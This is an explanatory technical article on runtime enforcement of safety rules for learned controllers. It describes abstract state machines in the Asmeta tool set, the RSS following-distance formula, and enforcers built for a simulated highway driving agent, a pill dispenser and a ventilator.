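# Runtime enforcement of rules on learned controllers using formal state-based models

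## What does it mean to enforce rules on a learned controller while it runs?

Runtime enforcement is a technique for keeping a running system within stated rules. A second program runs beside the system, reads its inputs and proposed actions, and intervenes when the next action would break a rule. Engineers apply the technique to learned controllers, such as neural networks, because training can make a controller skilled but doesn't guarantee how it will behave. A network that drives a car well for hours may still accelerate towards stationary traffic, and a small program that uses only distances and speeds can overrule it.

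A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that chooses actions using a policy it acquired through training. The policy maps what the controller observes to what it does next. A car's controller, for example, might take in distances and speeds and output a decision such as "accelerate". In reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a numerical reward, the controller is usually called the agent. Training adjusts the network's weights until the rewards are high, and those weights define the policy, so nobody writes the mapping down explicitly.

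A state describes the system and its surroundings at one moment, here the position, speed and lane of every car. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, and a rule divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be undone by anything that follows. "Never collide" is a safety property because nothing that happens after two cars touch can undo the collision, whereas "eventually arrive" is not, because a car still on the road may yet arrive. Many safety properties are invariants, which are conditions that hold in every reachable state, such as "the gap to the car in front is greater than zero".

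A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a stated property holds. An enforcer is a monitor that can also change the system's inputs, outputs or settings to keep the property true. It decides when and how to intervene by executing an enforcement model, a formal statement of the rules. Research groups write these models in different formal languages, such as abstract state machines, which update data structures by applying rules. Each rule has a guard, the condition under which it may fire.

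### The closed loop

The environment, meaning the road and the other traffic, produces an observation. The controller receives it and proposes an action. The enforcer receives both the observation and the proposal, and either lets the proposal through or replaces it with another action, so the controller itself needs no modification. The car executes the enforcer's output, which changes the traffic situation, and the environment produces a new observation. Engineers call this a closed loop because each output affects later inputs.

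Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues define enforcement mathematically in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. Let Σ be the set of all system states and A(Σ) the subset of safe ones. On input I, the system would produce output O and move from state σ to state σ′. If σ′ is outside A(Σ), the enforcer E replaces O with a new output O′ = E(I, O), which moves the system to a state σ″ inside A(Σ) instead.

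Enforcement depends heavily on how broadly unsafe states are defined. Bombarda and colleagues count a state as unsafe if it may lead to a violation, so a car that follows too closely has already left A(Σ) although it has hit nothing. Without that margin, the enforcer would often act too late to prevent a collision. They warn that even with it, the enforcer may need several corrective steps to bring the system back, and will sometimes fail, for instance when observations arrive too seldom or another vehicle abruptly changes its behaviour.

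### The highway case study

For its 2025 meeting, ABZ, a conference on rigorous state-based methods, gave researchers the shared problem of building a safety controller for a car on a simulated highway. Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk wrote the specification, and the traffic runs in highway-env, a driving simulator that Leurent published in 2018. The specification calls the car that the agent controls the ego vehicle. It fixes the vehicles' dimensions and maximum speed, and it distinguishes the hardest braking a car can achieve from the weaker braking that is always available to the ego vehicle. All vehicles drive in the same direction, and the number of lanes stays constant, at one or three in the supplied set-ups.

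The agent has five actions: FASTER, SLOWER, IDLE, LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT. Only the first three are useful on a single lane. The agent decides at fixed intervals, and the number of decisions per simulated second is the policy frequency. At 1 Hz the ego car is committed to each action for a full second, and at 2 Hz for half a second. Other vehicles may change their behaviour in between, so a car that was accelerating at one decision can be braking before the next.

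Each observation gives the presence, positions and speeds of the ego car and the four closest vehicles ahead of it within 200 metres. The limit of four applies across all lanes, so on a three-lane road the observation can omit a car in the ego car's own lane if four cars in the neighbouring lanes are slightly closer. The simulator rescales the numbers to between −1 and 1, because networks learn better from such inputs, and expresses the other cars' values relative to the ego car.

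For each lane configuration, the case study supplies two agents trained with deep Q-learning. This method trains a neural network to estimate, for each available action, the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The base agent gained reward for high speed and for staying in the right lane, and lost reward for collisions. The adversarial agent gained reward for collisions, high speed and frequent lane changes, so it seeks out crashes. This makes it a harsh test of an enforcer, because if the enforcer keeps it safe, the agent's own good habits cannot be the reason.

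The SLOWER action does not always slow the car. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found that the supplied agents do not operate the brake or accelerator directly. Instead, FASTER and SLOWER move a target speed up or down a scale from 0 to 40 metres per second in steps of 5, and a simple low-level controller brings the actual speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, SLOWER reduces the target to 15 and the car speeds up. In the written specification, braking always slows a moving car. An enforcer that replaces a bad action with SLOWER can therefore speed the car up when the specification assumes it will slow down, whatever the enforcer's own rules are.

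### One decision, from FASTER to SLOWER

Suppose the ego car is travelling at its target speed of 25 metres per second, and the next car in its lane is 55 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second. These figures are illustrative, as are the car length and accelerations below. The agent receives the rescaled observation, in which the 55 metres become 0.275, a fraction of the 200-metre range. Its network produces an estimate for each action, and the agent proposes FASTER because it has the highest estimate.

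The enforcer of Bombarda and colleagues first converts the observation back into metres and metres per second. The simulator gives positions for the cars' centres, so the enforcer subtracts one car length, say 5 metres, and gets a gap of 50 metres. It then computes the RSS distance, the minimum following distance under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, which allows for the ego car's response time and for hard braking by the car in front. With one decision per second, and 5 metres per second squared for every acceleration and deceleration, the formula gives 77.5 metres. The gap is smaller than this, so the guard of the distance rule holds and the model sets the output to SLOWER. Replacing an unsafe output before it takes effect is called output sanitisation. The target speed in the simulator drops to 20, and the car begins to slow. A second later the cycle repeats, and the agent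 can propose FASTER again.

In the same scene at two decisions per second, the ego car can correct itself sooner, so the RSS distance falls to about 49 metres and the 50-metre gap is just sufficient. The distance rule does not fire, and FASTER is allowed. Whether an action is allowed therefore depends on how soon the next decision comes as well as on the traffic.

### Why checking the network beforehand may fall short

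Experiments by Prebet and colleagues on this same highway suggest how hard it is to make sure that a network drives safely before anyone uses it. They trained a network that brakes and accelerates directly, as the specification intends, in highway-env's ordinary traffic. The cars ahead follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a model from the study of congestion under which emergency braking is rare. Then they made the front car brake hard and limited the ego car to its weaker, guaranteed braking. The network had hardly ever encountered an emergency stop in training, and it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which a careful driver could have avoided the collision.

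In a second attempt, Prebet and colleagues let the other cars begin emergency braking with a probability of 15 per cent in each control round and started most training runs from states that were still controllable. The resulting network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. They then checked it with NCubeV, a tool that examines all possible inputs in a stated range rather than a sample. NCubeV found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network chose an action that the safety condition forbids. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with braking traffic, so the test runs had been weak evidence of how the network behaves in dangerous situations. A few of these crashes also occurred when the ego car braked as hard as it could, which Prebet and colleagues traced to the simulator's coarse time steps. In almost all cases, the network still crashed with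 finer steps.

Verification, a mathematical proof about the network, is thus much more precise than testing. But the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network, so Prebet and colleagues shrank theirs to two layers of 16 neurons. They also had to assume that, among the more distant cars, each drives faster than the one behind it. After 1.9 hours of computation, they had an exact description of the network's faults but still no safe network. The network is hard to fix by editing its weights, because no single weight corresponds to a rule about following distance. Retraining changes the weights, so it requires a new proof.

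The difficulty grows outside a simulator, because nobody can list in advance the situations a car will meet on a public road. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue for provable runtime mechanisms because controllers learned from data often come with few formal guarantees and safety-critical systems must work in open environments. Rules also change. Many countries require drivers to keep to the rightmost free lane and others do not, and a preference trained into the weights is hard to remove. Bombarda and colleagues keep their rules in a separate model, which an engineer can replace without rebuilding the surrounding software.

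Verifying the network itself is still useful. A verified network can run without a supervisor, which matters where no obvious safe substitute action exists, and engineers can use a failed proof to find where the network is weak. Enforcement instead relies on a proof about the enforcement model. This model has only a handful of rules, so a tool can check it exhaustively far more easily than it can check the network. At run time, the enforcer then has to check only the current situation. Both approaches can use the same formula. Prebet and colleagues derived one condition for safe actions and used it both to verify their networks and to enforce safety during driving. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, another response to the ABZ problem, presents a shield that does the verification at run time. At each cycle, the shield sets a formal model to the current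 traffic situation and searches only as far ahead as the next cycle, which keeps the search short.

### Ways to intervene

A monitor on its own detects violations and raises an alarm, but it does not change the controller's action. An alarm helps if a person has time to respond, but it is seldom enough on a highway, where a decision is due every second.

Blocking removes forbidden actions from the agent's options and lets the agent choose among the rest. Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel built such a shield with ProB, a tool for executing and checking formal models. The agent picks one of the operations currently enabled in the model. A shield can also be mostly computed in advance. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes one for the same highway simulator that keeps a fixed distance of 20 metres. Computing it took from 0.1 seconds for two lanes at constant speed to 50 seconds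 for three lanes at variable speed.

Replacing overrides the proposed action with one the enforcer chooses, as in the step from FASTER to SLOWER. It needs only the proposed action from the controller, so it works with any controller. However, it ignores how the agent ranks the other actions. If FASTER is unsafe and IDLE is safe, a blocking enforcer can let the agent fall back on IDLE, while a rule that always substitutes SLOWER brakes more than necessary. Prebet and colleagues tried both designs on their first network. The design that took the network's best permitted action idled in 6.3 per cent of time steps, while the one that replaced unsafe actions with a fixed fallback never idled.

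Switching hands control to a simpler fallback controller, which engineers trust because they have verified it. Sha proposed this in 2001 as a way to use complex software without having to trust it. A fallback that acts for a single cycle is hard to distinguish from replacement. A fallback that stays in charge until the danger has passed needs a rule for when to hand control back, and a poor rule can make the system switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

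Enforcers also differ in how much of the system they can access. A black-box enforcer works only with inputs and outputs. A gray-box enforcer can also observe some internals through probes and adjust them through effectors, both of which the system's designers must provide. The extra information lets it compute better-targeted corrections. For example, it might lower a system's internal speed setting before the system outputs an unsafe action. The supplied highway agents have no such interfaces, so Bombarda and colleagues enforce rules from outside, using only the observation and the proposed action.

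## What is an abstract state machine, and how does it run beside another system?

Bombarda and colleagues run an abstract state machine (ASM) beside the highway agent as their enforcement model. The states of an ASM are data structures, and in each step the machine makes all the updates whose conditions hold, at the same time. Yuri Gurevich introduced these machines in the mid-1980s as "evolving algebras". Egon Börger later gave them their present name and spread their use as a method for designing computer systems. An ASM reads much like an ordinary program, with conditions and assignments, but each construct has an exact mathematical meaning. Engineers can therefore prove properties of a set of rules and then execute the same rules while a system runs.

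### States and steps

The state of an ASM consists of functions over data. *The ASMETA Approach to Safety Assurance of Software Systems* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two traffic lights that take turns showing green. The function stopLight maps each light to true if its red lamp is on and false otherwise, and goLight does the same for the green lamp. A function without arguments, such as phase, holds one value, like a variable in a program. A function name with particular arguments, such as stopLight(2), is called a location, and a state records the value at every location.

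An update has the form f(t) := v and gives the location f(t) the value v. Rules combine updates. The construct "if" attaches a guard to an update, "par" runs several rules in parallel, "forall" applies a rule to every member of a set, and "choose" picks one member without specifying which. Every step starts from a single main rule, which invokes the others.

In each step, the machine evaluates all guards and new values in the current state. Every rule whose guard holds adds its updates to an update set. The machine then applies the set at once to produce the next state, and locations without an update keep their values. Since all new values come from the old state, the order in which parallel rules are written makes no difference. For example, if one step contains both x := y and y := x, the two variables swap values, whereas a conventional program that ran these assignments in sequence would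 leave both with the original value of y.

ASMs classify functions by what may change them. The environment sets a monitored function, and the machine only reads it. For example, passed(50) becomes true after 50 seconds. The machine both reads and writes a controlled function, such as phase, so controlled functions carry information from one step to the next. The machine writes an out function for the environment to read. It computes a derived function from other functions by a fixed formula instead of storing its value. In the highway model, the gap to the car in front is a derived function computed from the positions of the two cars.

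An enforcement model receives observations from the live system through monitored functions and sends corrections back through out functions. An engineer can also attach invariants to the model, and a state counts as safe if all of them hold.

### Three steps by hand

The traffic lights go through a cycle of four phases. Both lights show red for 50 seconds, light 2 shows green for 120 seconds, both show red for another 50 seconds, and light 1 then shows green for 120 seconds. One rule handles each change of phase. Slightly simplified, the rule that ends the opening phase is:

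```
if phase = STOP1STOP2 and passed(50) then
   par
      stopLight(2) := false
      goLight(2)   := true
      phase        := GO2STOP1
   endpar
endif
```

Now suppose that an engineer adds an emergency button, which the original model does not have. A monitored function, emergency, is true while someone presses the button, and a new rule turns both lights red and returns the cycle to its start:

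```
if emergency then
   par
      forall n in {1, 2} do
         par
            stopLight(n) := true
            goLight(n)   := false
         endpar
      phase := STOP1STOP2
   endpar
endif
```

The machine begins in the phase STOP1STOP2 with both lights red.

| Step | Monitored values | Update set | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed(50) is true, emergency is false | stopLight(2) := false, goLight(2) := true, phase := GO2STOP1 | Light 1 red, light 2 green |
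| 2 | passed(120) is false, emergency is false | Empty | Unchanged |
| 3 | passed(120) is true, emergency is true | Both lights to red, phase := STOP2STOP1, phase := STOP1STOP2 | None |

In step 3, someone presses the button just as light 2 finishes its 120 seconds, so the guards of both the rule that ends light 2's turn and the emergency rule hold. Both rules turn light 2 red, which is harmless because the values agree, but they give phase two different values. An update set that assigns different values to the same location is inconsistent and has no next state. Asmeta's simulator reports the error and halts. A sequential program would have kept whichever assignment came last, and the clash might have gone unnoticed.

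The engineer can repair the machine by adding "and not emergency" to the guards of the four phase rules. The emergency rule's guard and any phase rule's guard are then mutually exclusive, meaning they can never hold in the same state. When the machine repeats step 3, only the emergency rule fires, both lights turn red, and phase becomes STOP1STOP2. The repair also gives the emergency rule priority over the phase rules, which the engineer had not specified before.

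A consistent machine can still behave badly. After the emergency, the cycle restarts from the phase that leads to light 2 turning green, even though light 2 has just had its turn, so the traffic at light 1 waits through a second turn for light 2. A check for inconsistent updates cannot find this flaw because no two updates conflict.

Inconsistent updates matter for enforcement because several rules usually write to the same output. If one rule outputs braking and another outputs acceleration in the same step, the enforcer has no action to return. Bombarda and colleagues avoid this in their driving model by making the guards mutually exclusive. According to Arcaini and colleagues, developers make this mistake quite often, especially in complex models. Their tool AsmetaMA checks for it automatically, along with six other common faults such as rules that can never fire. When they typed the wrong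 phase name in a refined version of the traffic light model, the tool caught the error by reporting that some phases could never occur.

### How an ASM differs from a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a set of transitions between them. It could represent the four phases of the traffic lights with one state each, but it is less suited to quantities. A counter without an upper limit needs infinitely many states, and a gap measured in metres can take any value in a range. A designer who uses a finite-state machine for driving therefore has to divide the gap into bands, such as "near" and "far", and choose the boundaries in advance. An ASM stores the number itself and can compare it with a threshold that depends on the current speeds.

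Gurevich argued that an ASM can imitate any algorithm step for step, at the algorithm's own level of detail, and in 2000 he proved this for sequential algorithms. This generality makes ASMs harder to verify. Asmeta's standard model checker, which explores every reachable state of a model, accepts only finite domains. The highway models contain real numbers, so Bombarda and colleagues needed nuXmv, a checker that can also handle infinitely many states.

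### Keeping the model connected to the running system

Most of this work uses the Asmeta tool set. Its developers began building it around 2004 because engineers had used ASMs widely but had few tools for them, and many doubted that the method was practical. An engineer writes a model in the language AsmetaL, runs it in the simulator AsmetaS, replays scripted scenarios with AsmetaV and checks temporal properties with AsmetaSMV. Other tools generate C++ code and test cases from the model. Researchers have applied Asmeta to systems including a haemodialysis device, an aircraft landing gear and a railway traffic system.

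Most of these tools serve engineers before a system goes into operation. Researchers use the term models@run.time for models that stay in use afterwards. Such a model is causally connected to the system it represents, so changes in the system update the model, and results from the model can change the system. An enforcement model needs both directions because observations keep its state current and its output alters what the system does next.

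*Model-based simulation at runtime with abstract state machines* (Scandurra, 2020) introduced Asmeta's framework for running a model beside another system. Its engine, AsmetaS@run.time, extends the ordinary simulator so that other programs can use it as a service. The engine can stop a model that takes too long, and it can return the model to its previous safe state after a failure, such as a violated invariant, an inconsistent update or an invalid input. This roll-back does not reverse changes in a physical system, so the enforcer still needs a safe action for that system.

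For highway driving, the enforcer and the simulator communicate through a REST interface, which lets one program call another with web requests. Before a drive, a component uploads the Asmeta model to the simulator, and the enforcer starts the model. In every control cycle, the enforcer supplies the latest observation as the values of the monitored functions, and the simulator executes exactly one step of the ASM. The enforcer then reads the action from the out function and passes it to the car. At the end of the drive, the enforcer stops the model.

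Because each cycle allows one step, the model must compute its decision in a single round of parallel updates. The web interface lets the two programs use different languages and operating systems. Bombarda and colleagues wrote their enforcer in Python and ran it under Linux, while the Java-based simulator ran under Windows on the same computer. Each decision requires one web request and one step of a general-purpose simulator, which is slower than running a few lines of compiled code.

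### From checking a program to correcting it

ASMs ran beside other software well before anyone used them for enforcement. At a 2011 conference on runtime verification, Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene described CoMA (Conformance Monitoring by Abstract State Machines), a monitor for Java programs. A programmer adds tags to the Java code to record which variables correspond to which functions of the model, and which methods count as steps. Whenever the program runs one of those methods, the monitor executes one step of the ASM and compares the ASM's state with the program's.

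A Java state s conforms to an ASM state S if the value of every observed program element e matches the value of the ASM function linked to it, meaning that val(e, s) corresponds to val(link(e), S). A step conforms if the states before and after it both conform. A run conforms if the initial states and every observed step conform and the model never violates an invariant.

Suppose the model of a counter adds 1 only while the counter is below 10, but the Java method always adds 1. If both start at 0, their states match for ten calls. On the eleventh call, the program reaches 11 while the model stays at 10, so the states no longer conform. The monitor reports the mismatch but leaves the program's counter at 11. A mismatch does not show whether the program or the model is wrong, and Arcaini and colleagues point out that programmers can also use the monitor to find mistakes in the specification.

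They compared the running time with that of JavaMOP, which translates its specifications into monitoring code that runs with the program. With the fastest version of CoMA, the counter test took about 50 times as long as with JavaMOP. A test that checks the correct use of a Java iterator, an object for going through a list, took about 9,500 times as long. Nearly all the extra time in the iterator test went into AsmetaS, which nobody had optimised for speed. They considered translating the ASM into Java to avoid this, but would then have had to prove that the translation preserved the model's meaning.

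Three later works moved from reporting errors to correcting them. Riccobene and Scandurra (2020) proposed the idea in *Exploring the Concept of Abstract State Machines for System Runtime Enforcement* and described it as work in progress. Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2021) designed an enforcer that adjusts a health-care system through interfaces the system provides. Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2025) presented the most complete version in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties*, adding formal definitions, enforcement from outside the system, a second medical case and measurements.

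### The enforcement framework

Bonfanti and colleagues apply their framework to a pill dispenser and a ventilator. The dispenser holds one medicine in each compartment. At the scheduled time it unlocks the compartment, sounds an alarm and lights a red lamp. After ten minutes the lamp begins to flash, and after another ten the system counts the dose as missed. The ventilator, the Mechanical Ventilator Milano, dates from the COVID-19 pandemic and has two modes. In controlled mode it sets the rhythm for a patient who cannot start a breath, and in support mode it assists each breath the patient starts.

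Like the highway enforcer, the framework separates safe from unsafe states, but it also marks a smaller region of the unsafe states in which the system has actually broken a safety assertion. When the next change would take the system from a safe state σ to an unsafe state σ′, a black-box enforcer can either block the change, so that the system stays in σ, or replace the output O with O′ = E(O), which leads to a safe state σ″. The same definition covers inputs, with I′ = E(I).

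Bombarda and colleagues' version, O′ = E(I, O), explicitly includes the observation. A correction based on the proposed action alone could not work, because whether FASTER is acceptable depends on the gap. The medical framework can also take the situation into account, because its enforcement model represents the system and its surroundings. Blocking, however, has no equivalent on the road, because a car that ignores a command keeps moving, whereas an enforcer can lock a pill dispenser and leave it in the same state.

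A gray-box enforcer, which works through probes and effectors, plans an adjusted change δ′ that takes the system from σ′ to a safe state σ″. Because the change starts from σ′ instead of σ, the system may already be in the unsafe region before the correction arrives. The enforcer therefore depends on having a margin between a state that might lead to harm and an actual violation, and on acting before the system crosses it.

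The ASM's role depends on the type of enforcement. In black-box enforcement, it contains only invariants and outputs either safe or unsafe. The enforcer locks the dispenser if its contents or schedule don't match the doctor's prescription. It also checks the ventilator's settings before ventilation starts. The apnoea lag, the longest pause before the ventilator takes over the patient's breathing, must be between 10 and 60 seconds, and breathing out must last between one and four times as long as breathing in. If a setting is out of range, the ventilator stays locked until the user corrects it.

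For gray-box enforcement, the ASM also works out the correction. Its rules follow a common pattern, where e is an event that the probes have picked up:

```
if not α(e) then
   if ρ(e) then enforcement plan endif
endif
```

Here α is the safety assertion, and ρ, the enforceability condition, states whether a correction can lead back to safety. For example, the ventilator's apnoea rule switches it to controlled mode if a patient in support mode has been breathing out for longer than the apnoea lag. For this rule, ρ is always true because the patient could die without the switch. The ventilator's own software should make the same switch, so the enforcer is a backup for temporary errors in that software. Another rule switches the ventilator from controlled to support mode if the patient starts three breaths in a row, to reduce the stress on the lungs.

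When a patient takes a pill late, the enforcer checks whether enough time remains before the next medicine. In a simulated run, a patient takes Fosamax at 6:16 instead of 6:00, and the next medicine, Moment, is due at 12:10. The delay shortens the gap between them from 370 to 354 minutes, which is less than the minimum for that pair, so the enforcer makes the dispenser skip the 12:10 dose. When a patient misses a pill, the enforcer moves it to a later time if the separation from the next medicines allows this, and otherwise drops it.

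### The control loop

The gray-box enforcer follows the MAPE-K loop, a pattern from research on self-managing computer systems. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared body of knowledge, which here includes the ASM. In the apnoea case, the monitor component regularly collects the probe values, such as the current mode and whether the patient is breathing in or out. If a value has changed, the analysis runs the ASM to determine whether an assertion is at risk of being violated. The planning component takes the correction from the ASM's out functions, and the execution component sets the ventilator's mode through the effectors.

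The loop's knowledge is never a perfect copy of the system, since probe values can arrive late or contain measurement errors, so designers have to decide how much discrepancy is acceptable. The framework also sets a time limit for the ASM to prevent a slow model from freezing the system. If the model exceeds the limit, control returns without any correction, and the system continues unprotected. A designer could instead choose a safe default action for that case, if the system has one.

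Designers should find conflicts between rules before deployment and resolve them by giving some rules priority. If a conflict still arises during operation, the framework puts the system into a fail-safe configuration.

### Five stages from design to change

Bonfanti and colleagues describe the use of the framework as a process with five stages:

1. Engineers write down the safety assertions, decide what the enforcer may observe and adjust, and choose a correction for each unsafe situation.
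2. They express these choices as an ASM and then validate and verify it with the Asmeta tools.
3. Programmers connect the framework to the particular system. Its core is a set of reusable Java components, but they have to write some code by hand because each system has its own probes and effectors.
4. They deploy the enforcer and run it together with the system.
5. Engineers revise the assertions and rules as requirements change.

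Support for the last stage was incomplete. A prototype let a supervisor add, change or remove invariants while the system was running. The simulator waited until the model was idle before making the change, and it rejected any new invariant that the current state already violated. The framework could not yet change correction rules during operation, which is a limitation for rules that people revise often, such as ethical ones.

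### What the medical cases measured

Bonfanti and colleagues examined whether the enforcer behaves as intended and how much time it takes. To check its behavior, they forced the two systems into unsafe situations and examined the traces. In each of the four traces they print, the enforcer blocked the system or made the planned correction. These runs show that the rules work in the situations the designers wrote them for, but not how the enforcer would handle situations nobody had foreseen. The researchers also verified the models before deployment but did not report the results.

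For the timing, they ran five gray-box scenarios on a desktop computer. The table gives the cycle in which the enforcer intervened.

| Scenario | System alone | Enforcer, including the ASM | ASM alone | Enforcer's share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pill, new time | 9 ms | 109 ms | 27 ms | 92% |
| Missed pill, dose dropped | 14 ms | 134 ms | 36 ms | 91% |
| Late pill, next dose skipped | 13 ms | 111 ms | 30 ms | 90% |
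| Ventilator, apnoea | 14 ms | 126 ms | 32 ms | 90% |
| Ventilator, lung stress | 15 ms | 187 ms | 51 ms | 93% |

The enforcer took about 90 per cent of the running time when it intervened, and between 32 and 97 milliseconds in cycles where it changed nothing. Bonfanti and colleagues attribute the overhead mainly to executing the ASM, because the simulator was built for checking designs, not for speed. But in their own figures, the ASM takes up only about a quarter of the enforcer's time in cycles where it changed nothing, so the rest of the framework must account for most of the delay there. A faster simulator would help, but probably less than they suggest.

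How much the delay matters depends on whether the system can wait. The pill dispenser can pause while the enforcer works, and a pill that arrives a few seconds late does no harm. A ventilator cannot pause, so Bonfanti and colleagues let it run in parallel with the enforcer and accepted the risk that a correction might come too late. They reduce this risk by having the enforcer look up corrections that engineers have worked out in advance. They also suggest building the enforcer into the ventilator's own software. They tested the enforcer by running the ventilator's code on one computer and the remote control system on another, not on a physical ventilator or with patients.

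Compiled code generated from the model could run faster, but code generators can introduce errors that are hard to find by testing. The model is therefore executed directly, so the rules that run are the ones engineers verified, provided that the simulator is correct.

Neither medical case involved a learned controller. Engineers wrote the software for both devices, and the research group had direct access to it, so the group knew which internal values to observe and what each one meant. Bonfanti and colleagues list AI-based systems as future work and suggest probabilistic ASMs for handling their unpredictable behaviour. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of a probe for "patient is breathing out" or an effector for "switch to controlled mode", because the meaning of its internal numbers is not known in advance. The highway enforcer therefore combines parts of both designs. It works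 only with inputs and outputs, like the checks on the ventilator's settings, but its ASM contains correction rules, as in the gray-box cases, and chooses the replacement action itself.

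## How does such a machine correct a learned driving agent?

The highway enforcer of Bombarda and colleagues is meant to keep a safe distance, help the car travel as far as it safely can and, on roads with several lanes, keep it in the rightmost free lane. Three of its four rules compare the gap to the car in front with thresholds derived from the RSS distance.

### The RSS distance, term by term

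Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No driver can rule out every accident, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it. They therefore derive a weaker requirement from the legal duty of care. A car must never cause an accident, and it must leave enough room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

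For one car following another in the same lane, the formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes as hard as any car can until it stops. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time and only then brakes, at the weaker rate it can always count on. The RSS distance is the gap at which the two cars would just touch:

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)² / (2·β_min) − v_f² / (2·β_max)
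```

If the result is negative, d is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car (the ego car), v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the response time. The rear car's greatest acceleration is a_max, its guaranteed braking rate is β_min, and the front car's hardest braking rate is β_max. The enforcer sets ρ to the time between decisions, which is 1 second at 1 Hz and 0.5 seconds at 2 Hz.

The rules assume that the rear car accelerates towards the braking front car until it responds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, explains that the rear car's behaviour before it responds is arbitrary within physical limits, and that full acceleration is the worst case. This case is realistic for a learned agent, which may choose FASTER just before the front car brakes.

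Suppose the ego car travels at 30 metres per second, the front car travels at 25, and every acceleration and braking rate is 5 metres per second squared.

| Term | Meaning | ρ = 1 s | ρ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Distance covered at the present speed during the response time | 30 m | 15 m |
| ½·a_max·ρ² | Extra distance from accelerating | 2.5 m | 0.625 m |
| (v_r + a_max·ρ)² / (2·β_min) | Ego car's braking distance from its increased speed | 122.5 m | 105.625 m |
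| v_f² / (2·β_max) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 62.5 m | 62.5 m |
| d | RSS distance | 92.5 m | 58.75 m |

The two cars' stopping distances confirm the result for a response time of 1 second. The front car stops after 62.5 metres. The ego car covers 32.5 metres while it speeds up to 35 metres per second and another 122.5 metres while it brakes, 155 metres in all. With a starting gap of 92.5 metres, it stops exactly at the front car's rear bumper. Halving the response time shortens the RSS distance by almost 34 metres. Half of that reduction comes from the braking term, because the ego car has less time to gain speed before it brakes.

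Bombarda and colleagues take their vehicle constants from the case study's specification but do not print them. A rate of 5 is plausible for hard braking, and Prebet and colleagues used it for both braking rates when they trained their second network. But the guaranteed rate, β_min, may well be lower. Bombarda and colleagues note that the required distance can exceed the 200-metre observation range even when the response time is almost zero. At the top speed of 40 metres per second, this can only happen if β_min is about 4 or less. With β_min at 4, the distance in the example rises from 92.5 metres to 123, so the thresholds in the experiments were probably longer than those in the table.

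The formula prevents a collision only if the car brakes as assumed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition, here the minimum gap, paired with a "proper response", here braking at β_min when the gap is about to become too small. The enforcer's response is SLOWER. When issued once a second, SLOWER requests an average deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the same as in the example, but only if the car is already travelling at its target speed.

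RSS is a natural choice for this task because the case study suggests it. Vu (2025) also found in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* that RSS made a learned highway agent safer.

### Four rules and their guards

When its guard holds, each enforcement rule writes a fixed action to the out function outAction.

| Strategy | Guard | Output |
|---|---|---|
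| Go super safe | The gap is at most an upper bound on the RSS distance | SLOWER |
| Go safe | The gap is at most the RSS distance | SLOWER |
| Go fast safely | The gap is larger than the RSS distance by a set percentage, such as 70 per cent | FASTER |
| Take the rightmost free lane | The lane directly to the right is free | LANE_RIGHT |

Go super safe and Go safe are alternative ways to reach the first goal, so each enforcement model contains only one of them. Bombarda and colleagues built four models, using SuperSafe, Slower and Faster on a single lane and KeepRight on three lanes. SuperSafe contains only Go super safe, and Slower contains only Go safe. Faster combines Go safe with Go fast safely, and KeepRight adds the lane rule to these two.

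In the worked example at 1 Hz, the Faster model outputs SLOWER for any gap up to 92.5 metres and FASTER for any gap above about 157 metres. The agent's own choice takes effect only in the 65 metres between these thresholds. At 2 Hz the thresholds are 58.75 and about 100 metres, so this range narrows to 41 metres.

The guards do not depend on the agent's proposal. A car that is too close gets SLOWER whether the agent proposed FASTER, IDLE or a lane change. "Go fast safely" also overrides harmless proposals, such as IDLE at a gap of 160 metres, because it serves the distance goal. These overrides do not weaken the protection, since the RSS distance already allows for full acceleration during one response time.

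The model departs from the formula when the ego car is at its top speed. The car cannot accelerate further, so Bombarda and colleagues set a_max to zero. Just below top speed they leave a_max unchanged, although the car would reach its limit partway through the response time. The rule is therefore stricter than necessary there, and the required distance drops abruptly at top speed. With the constants above, a response time of 1 second and a front car at 25 metres per second, the RSS distance is almost 182.5 metres just below 40 metres per second and 137.5 metres at exactly 40. A car 150 metres behind another would have to slow down at 39.9 metres per second but not at 40.

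### One action from several rules

The main rule runs the enforcement rules in parallel, and they all write to outAction, so their guards must be mutually exclusive. The distance rules cannot clash with each other, because no gap is both below the RSS distance and well above it. The lane rule can clash with either, so Bombarda and colleagues add "not rightLaneFree" to the guards of the distance rules. Written out in one piece, the main rule of KeepRight amounts to this:

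```
par
   if rightLaneFree then
      outAction := LANE_RIGHT
   endif
   if not rightLaneFree and actual_distance <= dRSS then
      outAction := SLOWER
   endif
   if not rightLaneFree and actual_distance > dRSS * gofast_perc then
      outAction := FASTER
   endif
endpar
```

The guards give the lane change priority, even when the ego car is too close to the car in front. That is sensible if the right lane is truly empty, because changing lanes then removes the danger without braking.

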